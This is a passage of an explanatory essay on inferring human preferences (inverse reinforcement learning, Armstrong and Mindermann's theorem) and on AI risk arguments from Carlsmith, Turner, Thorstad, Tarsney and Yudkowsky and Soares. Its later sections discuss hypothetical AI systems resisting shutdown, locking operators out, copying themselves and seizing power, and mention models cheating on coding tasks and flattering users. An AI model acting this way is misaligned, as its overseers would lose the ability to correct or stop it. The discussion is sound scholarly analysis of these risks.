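An AI can't work out what people would want on reflection without first learning something about what they want now. So suppose that Ana has a utility function that satisfies all four axioms and never changes. Could someone who watched her for long enough find out what it is? Earlier, a few questions about fruit were enough, but only because we took for granted that Ana chose whatever she preferred. An observer who knows only what she does has to work out what she wants and how well her choices serve it, both at once. (If preferences are nothing more than choices, this problem disappears, but then nobody can ever choose by mistake.)

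### From choices back to rewards

Computer scientists call this task inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. This works for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but a reward for cleaning a table is much harder to write down. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with people's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application of the method, which used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer which routes travellers prefer. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

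People don't always take the route they would like best, so researchers usually assume "noisy rationality", meaning that people are more likely to choose options they value more. The probability that someone chooses option a is

P(a) = exp(β·U(a)) / Σ<sub>b</sub> exp(β·U(b))

where the sum covers all the options and β measures how reliably the person picks what she values. Suppose a slice of cake is worth 1 to Ana and a salad is worth 0. If β is 0, she chooses at random. If β is 1, she takes the cake 73% of the time, and if β is 3, she takes it 95% of the time.

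An observer has to run this calculation backwards. If Ana takes the cake 73% of the time, β multiplied by the gap in utility is 1. The gap could be 1 with a β of 1, or 10 with a β of 0.1, so the observer can't tell from this percentage alone whether she likes cake a little and chooses carefully or likes it a lot and chooses carelessly.

Xing (2026) points out in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that when annotators split evenly between two AI answers, the answers may be about equally good, or one may contain a serious error that hardly anyone notices. The usual method treats both cases as a near tie, and collecting more votes only confirms the even split.

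Uneven attention can even make a reward model rank answers in the wrong order. Xing imagines three answers, A, B and C, where A is the best and C the worst. In each pair, most people choose the better answer, but A wins its comparisons narrowly because its advantages are hard to see, while B beats C easily. A standard reward model fitted to these votes ranks B above A, because B's large margin over C counts for more than A's two narrow wins.

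No set of scores can reproduce votes like these exactly. Xing looked for the same problem in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the votes was circular, meaning that no set of scores could account for it, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone. This doesn't show that limited attention was responsible because, as Xing notes, the votes came from many people responding to many prompts, and pooling them can create circles, as it did for the company board.

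Actions that lead to something else are hard to interpret. Suppose Ana walks through a park every morning to a café. She may like the park or just want coffee. Rawat and Rust describe a trivial reward function that always fits a person's behaviour perfectly, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. If Ana just wants coffee, this function would still reward the walk itself, so it would wrongly predict that she would keep walking through the park after the café closed.

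An observer can often resolve this kind of ambiguity by seeing what the person does once the café has closed. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, under the usual assumptions about how people choose, watching someone in two sufficiently different environments is enough to recover her rewards, apart from an arbitrary constant.

### Three reasons to take the cake

That proof assumes the observer already knows how Ana's wants lead to her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R and a "planner" p, which is whatever turns her wants into actions, including her biases and habits. The observer sees only the result, her policy π, which specifies what she does in each situation:

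p(R) = π

Suppose Ana always takes cake over salad. At least three pairs of planner and reward function fit.

| Ana is | Value of cake | Value of salad | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rational cake lover | 1 | 0 | She takes what she values most |
| An anti-rational cake hater | −1 | 0 | She takes what she values least |
| Indifferent, with a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | She takes cake, whatever she values |

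All three versions of Ana behave identically, but only the first would be pleased if an AI filled her fridge with cake. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. So if we assume nothing about Ana's planner, her behaviour rules out no reward function.

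The noisy-rationality formula seems to avoid this problem, but only because researchers assume that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they want. That assumption is surely sensible, but researchers can't infer it from the choices, because a β of 1 with cake worth 1 gives the same probabilities as a β of −1 with cake worth −1.

### Watching for longer

More observations don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what Ana would do in every situation. Suppose the café raises the price of cake by €2 and she still buys it. She may value cake at more than €2. She may also hate cake and choose the worst option, which is to lose money and eat cake. Or she may be following a fixed habit that includes paying the higher price. If she says she loves cake, her answer is also behaviour, and a planner that makes a cake hater eat cake could also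 make her praise it.

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes an "easy goal inference problem" in which you have unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible series of observations. The task is to find a reasonable approximation of what she wants. Christiano thought that even this version of the problem was "wide open".

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data, doesn't solve this problem. They measure how complicated something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Any pair that fits Ana's behaviour can be used to generate that behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The habit explanation is about as simple as any explanation could be, because it needs only a program for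 the behaviour plus a line or two saying that she does this regardless and values nothing. Adding two minus signs to a program for the cake lover turns it into one for the cake hater, so simplicity can barely distinguish what Ana wants from the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most of us would accept is much more complicated than the habit explanation. It has to include how strongly each bias affects each decision, such as why irrelevant digits change what people will pay for some products more than for others. They offer this part as a conjecture, and it is less convincing. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, just as complicated laws of physics might be the shortest description of the universe. Even then, it would be only a few characters of code shorter than the cake-hater explanation, which isn't much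 reason to trust it.

### A hundred meals

Armstrong and Mindermann say that choosing the wrong pair can lead to "high regret", meaning a large difference between the best result an AI could have achieved for Ana and the result it did achieve, both measured by her true reward function.

Suppose an AI will serve Ana 100 meals, each of them cake or salad. Salad is worth 0 to her, and cake is worth 1 if she loves it or −1 if she hates it. If the AI decides that she loves cake and serves nothing else, but she hates it, the total is −100. Serving only salad would have given 0, so the regret is 100, the highest possible in this example. The AI could hedge by serving 50 of each, and its regret would then be 50 whether she loves cake or hates it. Any other split has a larger worst-case regret, because it raises the regret in one of the two cases.

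This illustrates a general result, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work, that whatever an AI does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. An AI that can't rule out any reward function can't rule out that one. But the result concerns only the worst case, not how likely it is. If we are nearly certain that Ana doesn't hate cake, we shouldn't worry much about her hundred slices.

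### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Nobody seriously thinks that people systematically pursue what they hate. One commenter on a post by Armstrong said he had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this was enough to discard any theory on which he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that a particular absurd reward function is easy to reject, but said that a huge number of others would remain. He thought that anyone who kept adding assumptions to exclude them would end up specifying the right answer by hand. The commenter replied that a few tests could still remove most of the harmful ones. Neither could settle the disagreement, because nobody had written down a set of assumptions and shown that it was enough.

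The same behaviour can be rational under opposite goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has a strong hand and calls a confident bet from her opponent. She may want his money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are even better.

In practice, we could watch what she does when she knows his cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but say we would be relying on normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People seem to share many of these. *normative assumptions regret* observes that almost everyone agrees that anchoring, which led students with high social security numbers to offer more for a keyboard, is a bias and not something people value.

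So the natural reply to the theorem is to build such assumptions into AI systems. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) does this for annotators' ratings. Its method uses a language model to judge whether a comparison probably reflects a cognitive bias, then lowers β for that comparison so that it counts for less. This could work well for biases that everyone recognises. But it lets the language model decide what counts as a bias, and people disagree about some of the most important cases. For example, people who make Allais's choices may be making a mistake, or they may just care about certainty.

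In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that very mild errors in a model of how people choose can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that treating a person's systematic biases as random errors can be worse than not learning from her behaviour at all.

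Chan and colleagues also found that someone's irrationality can help an observer learn what they want, if the observer models it correctly. The formula for noisy rationality suggests why. A perfectly rational chooser takes the cake every time, whether she likes it a little or a lot. If Ana's choices are noisy and we know her β, we can tell how much she likes cake from how often she takes it.

Another approach is to learn people's biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this on simulated decision-makers, some of whom gave too much weight to immediate rewards. Learning how they chose mostly led to better results than assuming they were optimal or noisily rational. The exceptions included some cases without noise, where assuming optimal behaviour did better, perhaps because even a biased decision-maker who eventually reaches the best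 place shows the observer where it is. But such methods need a starting assumption. One method that Armstrong and Mindermann call promising begins with noisy rationality and adjusts it to fit the behaviour, so it still assumes that people roughly pursue what they want.

### Telling an AI or showing it

Perhaps an AI should ask people what they want. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns from human demonstrations. These can't reveal whether a person ignored a feature of the task because she didn't care about it or because she wasn't paying attention, so the robot explains in plain language what it thinks she wants. The theorem still applies to her answer, since speech is behaviour, but most people would accept the assumption that she is trying to tell the truth.

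She also has to be able to put her preferences into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well people do this. In their online experiment, 267 American adults first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still in view, they wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They then made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. Two agents using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each person's new choices, one from the first 13 choices and the other from the written instructions. Participants had a reason to take the task seriously because an agent's choice could determine their bonus.

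| What the agent knew about the participant | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between 71% and 74% is small but unlikely to be due to chance. As few as two choices were as useful as a participant's instructions, as long as the choices weren't easy. A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices predicted 75% of the new ones correctly, so the agent was probably using most of the useful information in them. We shouldn't expect accuracy close to 100%, because people don't always answer the same question the same way.

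Ellis and Huang think the main problem was that participants struggled to describe their preferences. Instructions written by Claude did about as well as the choices themselves, although those written by GPT-5.4 did no better than the participants'. The advantage of choices over instructions was largest for people who often made choices like Allais's, which may be hard to put into words.

The agent that learned from choices was more accurate for 46% of participants, the one that learned from instructions was more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants also had to pick one of the two to act for them. Excluding ties, only 56% picked the more accurate one, which isn't clearly better than chance. So an AI can't solve the problem just by asking people how they would like it to learn their preferences.

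### Predicting someone without knowing what she wants

Ellis and Huang treat the 13 new choices as the truth about what each participant prefers. This is reasonable for modest bets, but it means their experiment measures how well an AI can predict choices. If a participant makes Allais's choices but, like Savage, would correct them on reflection, an agent that copies her original choices scores higher than one that makes the corrected choices. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her words and choices conflict, for instance because she gives in to temptation.

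An AI could predict what any of the three versions of Ana will eat without knowing what she wants. If it thinks she takes cake out of habit when she actually loves it, it will still predict every meal correctly, but it could not work out from those predictions whether to bake her a cake for her birthday.

Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person lets an AI imitate her but not do better than her. To do better, the AI needs to know which of her choices were mistakes, and a more accurate model wouldn't provide that information. He thinks simple assumptions about mistakes are good enough in narrow areas, such as driving from one place to another, which fits the success with Google Maps. He doubts they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company, where people disagree much more about what counts as a mistake.

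## The argument that AI will seek power

An AI that misreads people's preferences will serve them badly. But many people who worry about AI fear instead that it will take control from humans to achieve its own goals. That could happen whether or not anyone understands what people want, so this argument may not depend on humans having utility functions.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the argument in six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it.

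| Premise | Where human preferences enter |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are very capable, make plans, and understand what power over people would let them do | Hardly at all |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | People want what the systems can do |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | Designers intend some behaviour and not other behaviour |
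| 4. Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | Designers' intentions again, and prices as a measure of damage |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | People lose the ability to get what they want, whatever that is |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | Somebody has to judge that the outcome is bad |

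Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability and estimated the overall risk at about 5%. A year later he raised it to more than 10%.

The second premise requires people to want things, but not to want them consistently. A company that prefers more profit to less has a reason to buy a system that plans well, even if its customers reverse their preferences as often as the gamblers in Las Vegas. The trillion-dollar figure is only there to show that the damage is very large, so it doesn't need to be exact. It serves that purpose even though prices depend on what people will pay, which a few digits of a social security number can change. The last premise is a value judgement, and whether people with conflicting or changing preferences can make it is a separate question.

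### What the designers intended

The human side of the argument depends mostly on the word "unintended". Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with an AI system's objectives. If a system designed to make money on the stock market loses money because it wrongly predicted that a share would rise, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, and failures like the trading loss to an employee giving a bad presentation.

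Having an intention requires much less than having a utility function. Carlsmith assumes that designers generally don't intend their systems to lie, steal, harm people or resist being shut down. Someone can have those intentions without being able to rank a career in law against one in music. Carlsmith admits that designers' intentions also have gaps. Designers may never have considered how a robot should react to an asteroid impact, so there may be no fact about what they intended. He is also unsure how to classify cases where a designer thinks a system will probably seek power but releases it anyway. He counts the result as unintended and concedes that this isn't very principled.

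The argument still works if people's intentions change. Suppose that in January the owners of the chemical plant want more output, and in March they want a cleaner river and try to change the system's objective. If the system locks them out, it is doing something they didn't intend in either month. The owners can say that they didn't want to be locked out, so no one has to infer this from a record of their choices.

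Carlsmith also denies that a fully aligned system must share its designer's values, "and still less, the designer's 'utility function'", if it makes sense to say the designer has one. A cleaning robot doesn't need to know its owner's views on politics or romance. It could shut itself down or ask when something happens that its designers didn't plan for.

### What the AI has to be like

The argument makes more demands on the AI. It has to plan, which for Carlsmith means using a model of the world to choose actions that lead to outcomes it rates highly. His standard example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco. Some people doubt that humans really think this way, but he only requires that they come close enough for us to predict what they will do. He says he is *not* assuming that:

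- it is helpful to think of the system as maximising expected utility
- the system contains an explicit objective function
- its objectives are simple, long-term or constant across circumstances
- it plans all the time
- it is a single agent, as opposed to many simpler systems working together
- it can modify itself or go on learning
- anyone can easily tell whether it is planning.

So showing that advanced AI won't have a stable utility function doesn't refute Carlsmith's argument. But the more loosely we define planning, the less we can predict from it. Carlsmith thinks confusion about such concepts is one of the most likely ways for his argument to mislead.

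### Why different goals could lead to the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for instrumental convergence in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. Bostrom argued that some things make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

If the system that runs the chemical plant really does pursue tonnes per day, it has a reason to keep running, because it will produce nothing if someone switches it off. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from giving it a different goal, because it would then produce less. More money, better technology and greater intelligence would also help it produce more. The same reasons would apply if it were making paperclips or curing diseases.

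Carlsmith groups these under power, which he says is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". A badly designed system can do harm without seeking power. He imagines one that controls an electrical grid and sends electricity to town A but not town B during storms. That may be terrible for town B, but engineers can switch the system off and fix it. That would be much harder if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations or blocked their attempts to remove it.

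Simple systems already learn to control resources that nobody rewarded them for controlling. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both learned to control blocks and ramps, because these affected who could see whom. The experiment took place in a small simulated world, and Carlsmith isn't sure how much the players were planning.

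Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could have exceptions. The grid system might know that more computing power would help town A, yet never consider a plan to get it, because its training discouraged such thoughts. That would be good news, but the system would have to consistently ignore an option it understood to be useful, and Carlsmith suspects this would be hard to arrange.

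Human preferences play a very small part in this reasoning. They explain why somebody might want to switch off the chemical plant's system, but that person only needs to prefer turning it off to leaving it on. The system's reason to resist comes from its own goal, which is measured in tonnes.

### Three futures against one

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. A small case shows how it works. Suppose an AI system can let its operators shut it down, which leads to one end state, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. It cares only about where it ends up. We don't know its reward function, so we draw a reward for each of the four end states independently from the same range of numbers. Each state then has the same chance of being the best, so

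P(the best end state requires staying on) = 3/4

The system would avoid shutdown three times in four. If staying on led to 99 end states, it would avoid shutdown 99 times in 100.

The rewards don't have to be independent. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 4, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the largest reward in a state that the system can reach only by staying on. Turner and colleagues use rearrangements like these to explain what they mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

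They define a state's power as roughly the average reward a perfect planner could get from there, across many possible reward functions. If the rewards in the small case are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the shutdown state gives an average of 1/2. Staying on lets the system choose the best of three states, which gives an average of 3/4, so staying on gives it more power. The general theorem covers much more complicated environments, including ones where actions have uncertain results. It requires a kind of symmetry, in which the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, once we relabel the states.

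All these rewards are the AI's, and the calculation includes no human utility function. The result would be the same if the threat to the system came from a falling rock instead of an operator.

The theorem describes what the best possible policies would do, and a trained system may not follow one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions a later result by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli that covers a broader class of decision-makers, provided that someone could redirect them towards many different goals. But it also notes Turner's argument that trained systems don't optimise reward. It is still unknown whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

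### Wanting money without robbing a bank

A system could find power useful and still not take over the world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that defenders of the argument move too quickly between three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
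- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad would find more money useful for many of his goals, but he says it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. So Goal Realization can be true of money without implying that everyone would rob a bank to get it. Most people pursue money to some extent by working for it, but very few try to rule the world, and most would find the prospect unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

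Defenders usually argue for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit by adding that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that the degree of misalignment matters. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly a threat. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered people, or care so much about something else that it was willing to disempower them for it.

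The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example of how this might happen. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone on Earth tumours to test more drugs. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older language model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then proposed this plan. GPT-4o refused and explained why the plan was wrong.

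This is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do in the middle of a long task, since a model can give the right answer in a conversation and act differently elsewhere. But it counts against assuming that an AI will treat an instruction as a formula and ignore everything else people care about. A separate argument concerns whether training would give a system the wrong goals anyway.

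### Counting sheep

Thorstad also doubts that Turner and colleagues' theorem supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He argues that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering humanity, and that an agent could want to keep its options open to save the whales. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an AI's options, for instance by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

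A second problem is how we count the options. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, all much like counting sheep, that a system can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and staying outside still leads to three, the best of the 13 is in Dreamland with probability 10/13, or about 77%. By the same reasoning as before, most systems would choose to go there.

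If that conclusion is right, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it is wrong because an intelligent system would see that the dream states are all alike, then counting states doesn't reliably predict what the system will do. I suspect most defenders would choose the second answer and say that the outside world offers more ways to achieve most *real* goals than Dreamland does. That is plausible for goals involving tonnes of chemicals, but it depends on facts about chemicals rather than on the theorem.

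Designers also don't choose a reward function by shuffling numbers. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of someone who would rather rob her than help her, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have ended up with those values. We can't infer much about a particular system from the 18 arrangements out of 24 until we know how its developers trained it.

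These criticisms concern the AI's values and how it comes to have them. Thorstad uses people as examples of agents who care about several things at once, but his argument doesn't depend on people being inconsistent. A perfect expected utility maximiser would also refuse to rob the bank if it assigned robbery a low enough utility.

### When power predicts what an AI will do

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in instrumental convergence. He imagines an agent that maximises expected utility, is certain that its utilities won't change, and has a randomly generated utility function. The agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction,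 as more money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept at least a small risk to reach it.

Real choices usually involve giving up some options to get others, and then it may be unclear which position has more power. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible position by power could reliably predict what such an agent will choose. His proof works with any number of outcomes from three upwards. With four, the agent might face this choice:

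- Veto: rule out any one outcome, and get each of the other three with probability 1/3.
- Boost: raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and get each of the others with probability 1/6.

| Agent | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (one outcome is worth 0, the others 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome is worth 1, the others 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

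The easily pleased agent wants the veto to avoid the one thing it dislikes, while the other agent wants the boost. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals can't predict which one it will choose.

No expected utility maximiser would prefer any other position to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts most about an AI with a good chance of controlling everything. It predicts much less about an AI with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, such as a quiet life.

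Power in this sense doesn't always come at someone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each of them could get any topping by asking. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. They would have to compete for power only if they wanted different toppings and wouldn't give way. Similarly, an AI has no need to overpower people who will let it do whatever it likes, so human preferences matter here. But people can object to what the AI is doing without having a ranking of everything else it might do.

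Tarsney's doubts, like Thorstad's, are about predicting the AI and would remain even if every human had a perfect utility function. He doesn't claim that real systems will have anything like random goals, and he says that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent AI seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) sensibly concludes that such criticisms "do not dissolve the safety concern, but they change the empirical burden". Defenders of the argument have to show how particular systems behave.

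### From human minds to artificial ones

Human inconsistency could still be indirect evidence that advanced AI won't maximise a single utility function. Heylighen (2026) makes an argument of this kind in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He thinks natural selection gave animals many separate mechanisms for choosing well, such as a dislike of bitter tastes that makes them spit out poisonous berries. In humans, these mechanisms often conflict. A dieter eats without restraint when hungry, then remembers the diet when less hungry. Heylighen considers this conflict an advantage because competing values keep each other from going to extremes and help people adapt to new situations.

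He concludes that a truly intelligent AI must be similarly flexible, and that one that pursued only paperclips would be useful for only a few narrow tasks. He thinks language models already have some of this flexibility because they learn from text written by people with many different values.

Heylighen also argues that maximising a realistic utility function is impossible. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves a turn and 60 turns a game, has around

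30<sup>60</sup> ≈ 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>

sequences of moves, far too many to examine. An AI trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds, as well as people. He therefore rejects instrumental convergence.

This is a good objection to a perfect maximiser, but chess programs beat the best humans without examining every sequence of moves. The system at the chemical plant wouldn't need a complete list of obstacles to notice an operator reaching for the off switch. Heylighen also says that language models lack the drive to survive that evolution gave to animals. That may be true, but the plant's system doesn't need such a drive, because it has a reason to keep running as long as it is trying to produce chemicals.

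Some writers on internet forums suggest instead that an AI's goals may be unstable, changing with its situation. For example, two systems might both learn to go from A to B to C to D. One wants to reach D from the start, while the other wants B when it is at A, C when it is at B, and D when it is at C. They behave identically in training, so rewarding success doesn't favour either. In an unfamiliar situation, the second might want something different. Trying to take over the world would create many unfamiliar situations, so an AI like the second might abandon the attempt partway through.

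Part of the case for this view is that there are many more ways for goals to vary with context than to stay the same. This is another counting argument, and it has the weakness Thorstad found in Turner and colleagues' version, which is that training doesn't pick goals at random. Developers also want systems that can finish long projects when something unexpected happens, and a system that changed its aims whenever its surroundings changed would be bad at that.

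### Power without a utility function

Even if these writers are right and advanced AI turns out to be as inconsistent as people are, it could still seek power, as people do. Carlsmith notes that most of us don't try to start a billion-dollar company, because we probably wouldn't succeed, but almost anyone would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. He thinks nearly all humans seek power in some circumstances, especially when it is easy to get and keep.

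Ana's pizza preferences are circular, but she can use money to buy onion, pineapple or mushroom. If her tastes change between Monday and Tuesday, money will still be useful on Tuesday. People save for retirement without knowing what they will want at seventy.

To resist shutdown, an AI needs to prefer staying on when the time comes. It could have that preference even if its other preferences were incomplete or circular. But if it couldn't rank staying on against being switched off, it would have no such reason to resist. Changing goals could also make an AI less dangerous, because it might abandon a plan that takes years. However, some of the steps that worry Carlsmith, such as an AI making unauthorised copies of itself, might take only minutes. And an AI that changed its mind after taking control wouldn't necessarily hand control back.

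The comparison with people is reassuring in one way, since most people never try to take over anything. Carlsmith attributes this partly to ethics and partly to circumstances. People have roughly the same abilities as their neighbours, and laws and other people restrain them. Ethics and circumstances, rather than inconsistent preferences, also explain why Thorstad leaves the bank alone. An AI much more capable than everyone around it might not face the same limits, so its behaviour would depend more on whether it had something like ethics.

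Maximising a utility function is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI to be dangerous. The grid system could maximise a function that gives a very low score to any plan that involves seizing power, and Tarsney allows that an agent might have an aversion to power-seeking for its own sake.

Assuming that an AI has stable, consistent goals mainly makes it easier to predict. Tarsney can say that almost any maximiser would choose a position that extends its range of options in every direction, knowing nothing else about it. Nobody can say that about an agent whose goals conflict or change, so to judge whether such a system would resist being switched off, we would have to know a good deal about how its developers trained it and what it does when an operator tries to switch it off.

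## The argument that AI will pursue the wrong goals

The second main argument for catastrophic risk is that a capable AI will pursue the wrong goals. Because this argument involves comparing the AI's goals with human values, it seems more likely than the argument about power to depend on humans having a utility function.

### The same perfect day forever

Yudkowsky gave a well-known version of the argument in *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay on the website Read the Sequences. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, our desire not to repeat the same thing over and over. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends, but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything or helped anyone. A third, which Yudkowsky isn't sure is possible, makes real discoveries but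 has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. He concludes that losing one part of what people value could make the future almost worthless.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not see endless repetition as pointless. He expects most minds to explore only while exploring helps them find something better, then stick with the best thing they have found. He thinks the human taste for novelty for its own sake is an accident of our evolution.

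Although the essay treats human values as something a designer could specify, its argument requires only that they have many parts, some of them essential, and not that those parts be consistent with each other. For example, someone with circular preferences among pizza toppings can still prefer a varied future to one endlessly repeated day, and that preference is enough to agree with Yudkowsky about boredom.

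### Sugar and sucralose

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems strange preferences that nobody intended. Their main analogy is evolution, which favoured human ancestors who ate energy-rich food. Humans came to like sweetness, then invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book, an AI system might similarly find that the best way to achieve its goal is to drug people so that they express happiness, or it might want something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

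An AI that cared about people a little could still care about them in the wrong way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an AI spends a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might govern everyone by the values of the 2020s, even after people had outgrown them.

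That last example is only a problem if human values change, so Yudkowsky and Soares aren't assuming that values are stable. They see change as another way for an AI to go wrong. They also call it "ridiculously doomed" to try to list every human desire and give each a permanent weight. They think designers could in principle build an AI that aims at whatever people are trying to do, or would try to do if they were wiser, but not reliably with current methods.

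Most critics of the book attack its claims about training. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that evolution is a poor analogy for training because it can select only genes, which don't contain what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, adjusts all the network's connections directly. They think this is more like raising a child in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, because the child will very probably come to agree.

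Barnett and colleagues also object that no observation seems to count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares cite AI systems cheating on coding tasks, flattering users and making antisemitic remarks as evidence of "alien drives", but people do all these things too. When systems behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training would make them seem friendly whatever they wanted. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

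The comparison is a little unfair, because the AI was trained for months until it seemed friendly and the colleague wasn't. But the AI's good behaviour is still some evidence that its goals are good. Carlsmith makes the same point more gently in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, arguing that people who treat bad incidents as evidence that alignment is hard should treat the lack of more such incidents as evidence that it is easier.

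How human an AI's goals are may depend on how it was trained. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) suggests that language models have roughly human goals because they learn by imitating human text. But developers now also train them to solve problems whose answers a computer can check. This is closer to how developers trained AlphaZero, a program that plays chess in ways people find alien, and it may make the models' goals less human.

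Human-like goals might not be safe either. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues thought that a person who became superintelligent would be dangerous, because she would have preferences that others don't share. If so, humanity's lack of a common utility function is a reason to worry more.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that culture changes human values in ways that are hard to predict, so the book's argument would also imply that our descendants will have worthless lives and kill anyone weaker than themselves. One commenter replied that random changes to an engine's design will ruin it, but a good engineer can change it without doing so. This answers Hanson only if people guide cultural change more deliberately than they guide the training of AI. Anyone who rejects the risk argument because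 human values keep changing should side with Hanson and deny that differing from today's values is bad in itself.

### How close is close enough

Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts article on counterarguments, thinks small differences between an AI's values and ours may be harmless. Reflection could lead different people, or even the same person, to different values, so human values are more like a region than a point. If an AI's values fell inside that region, you might be no worse off than if other people were in charge.

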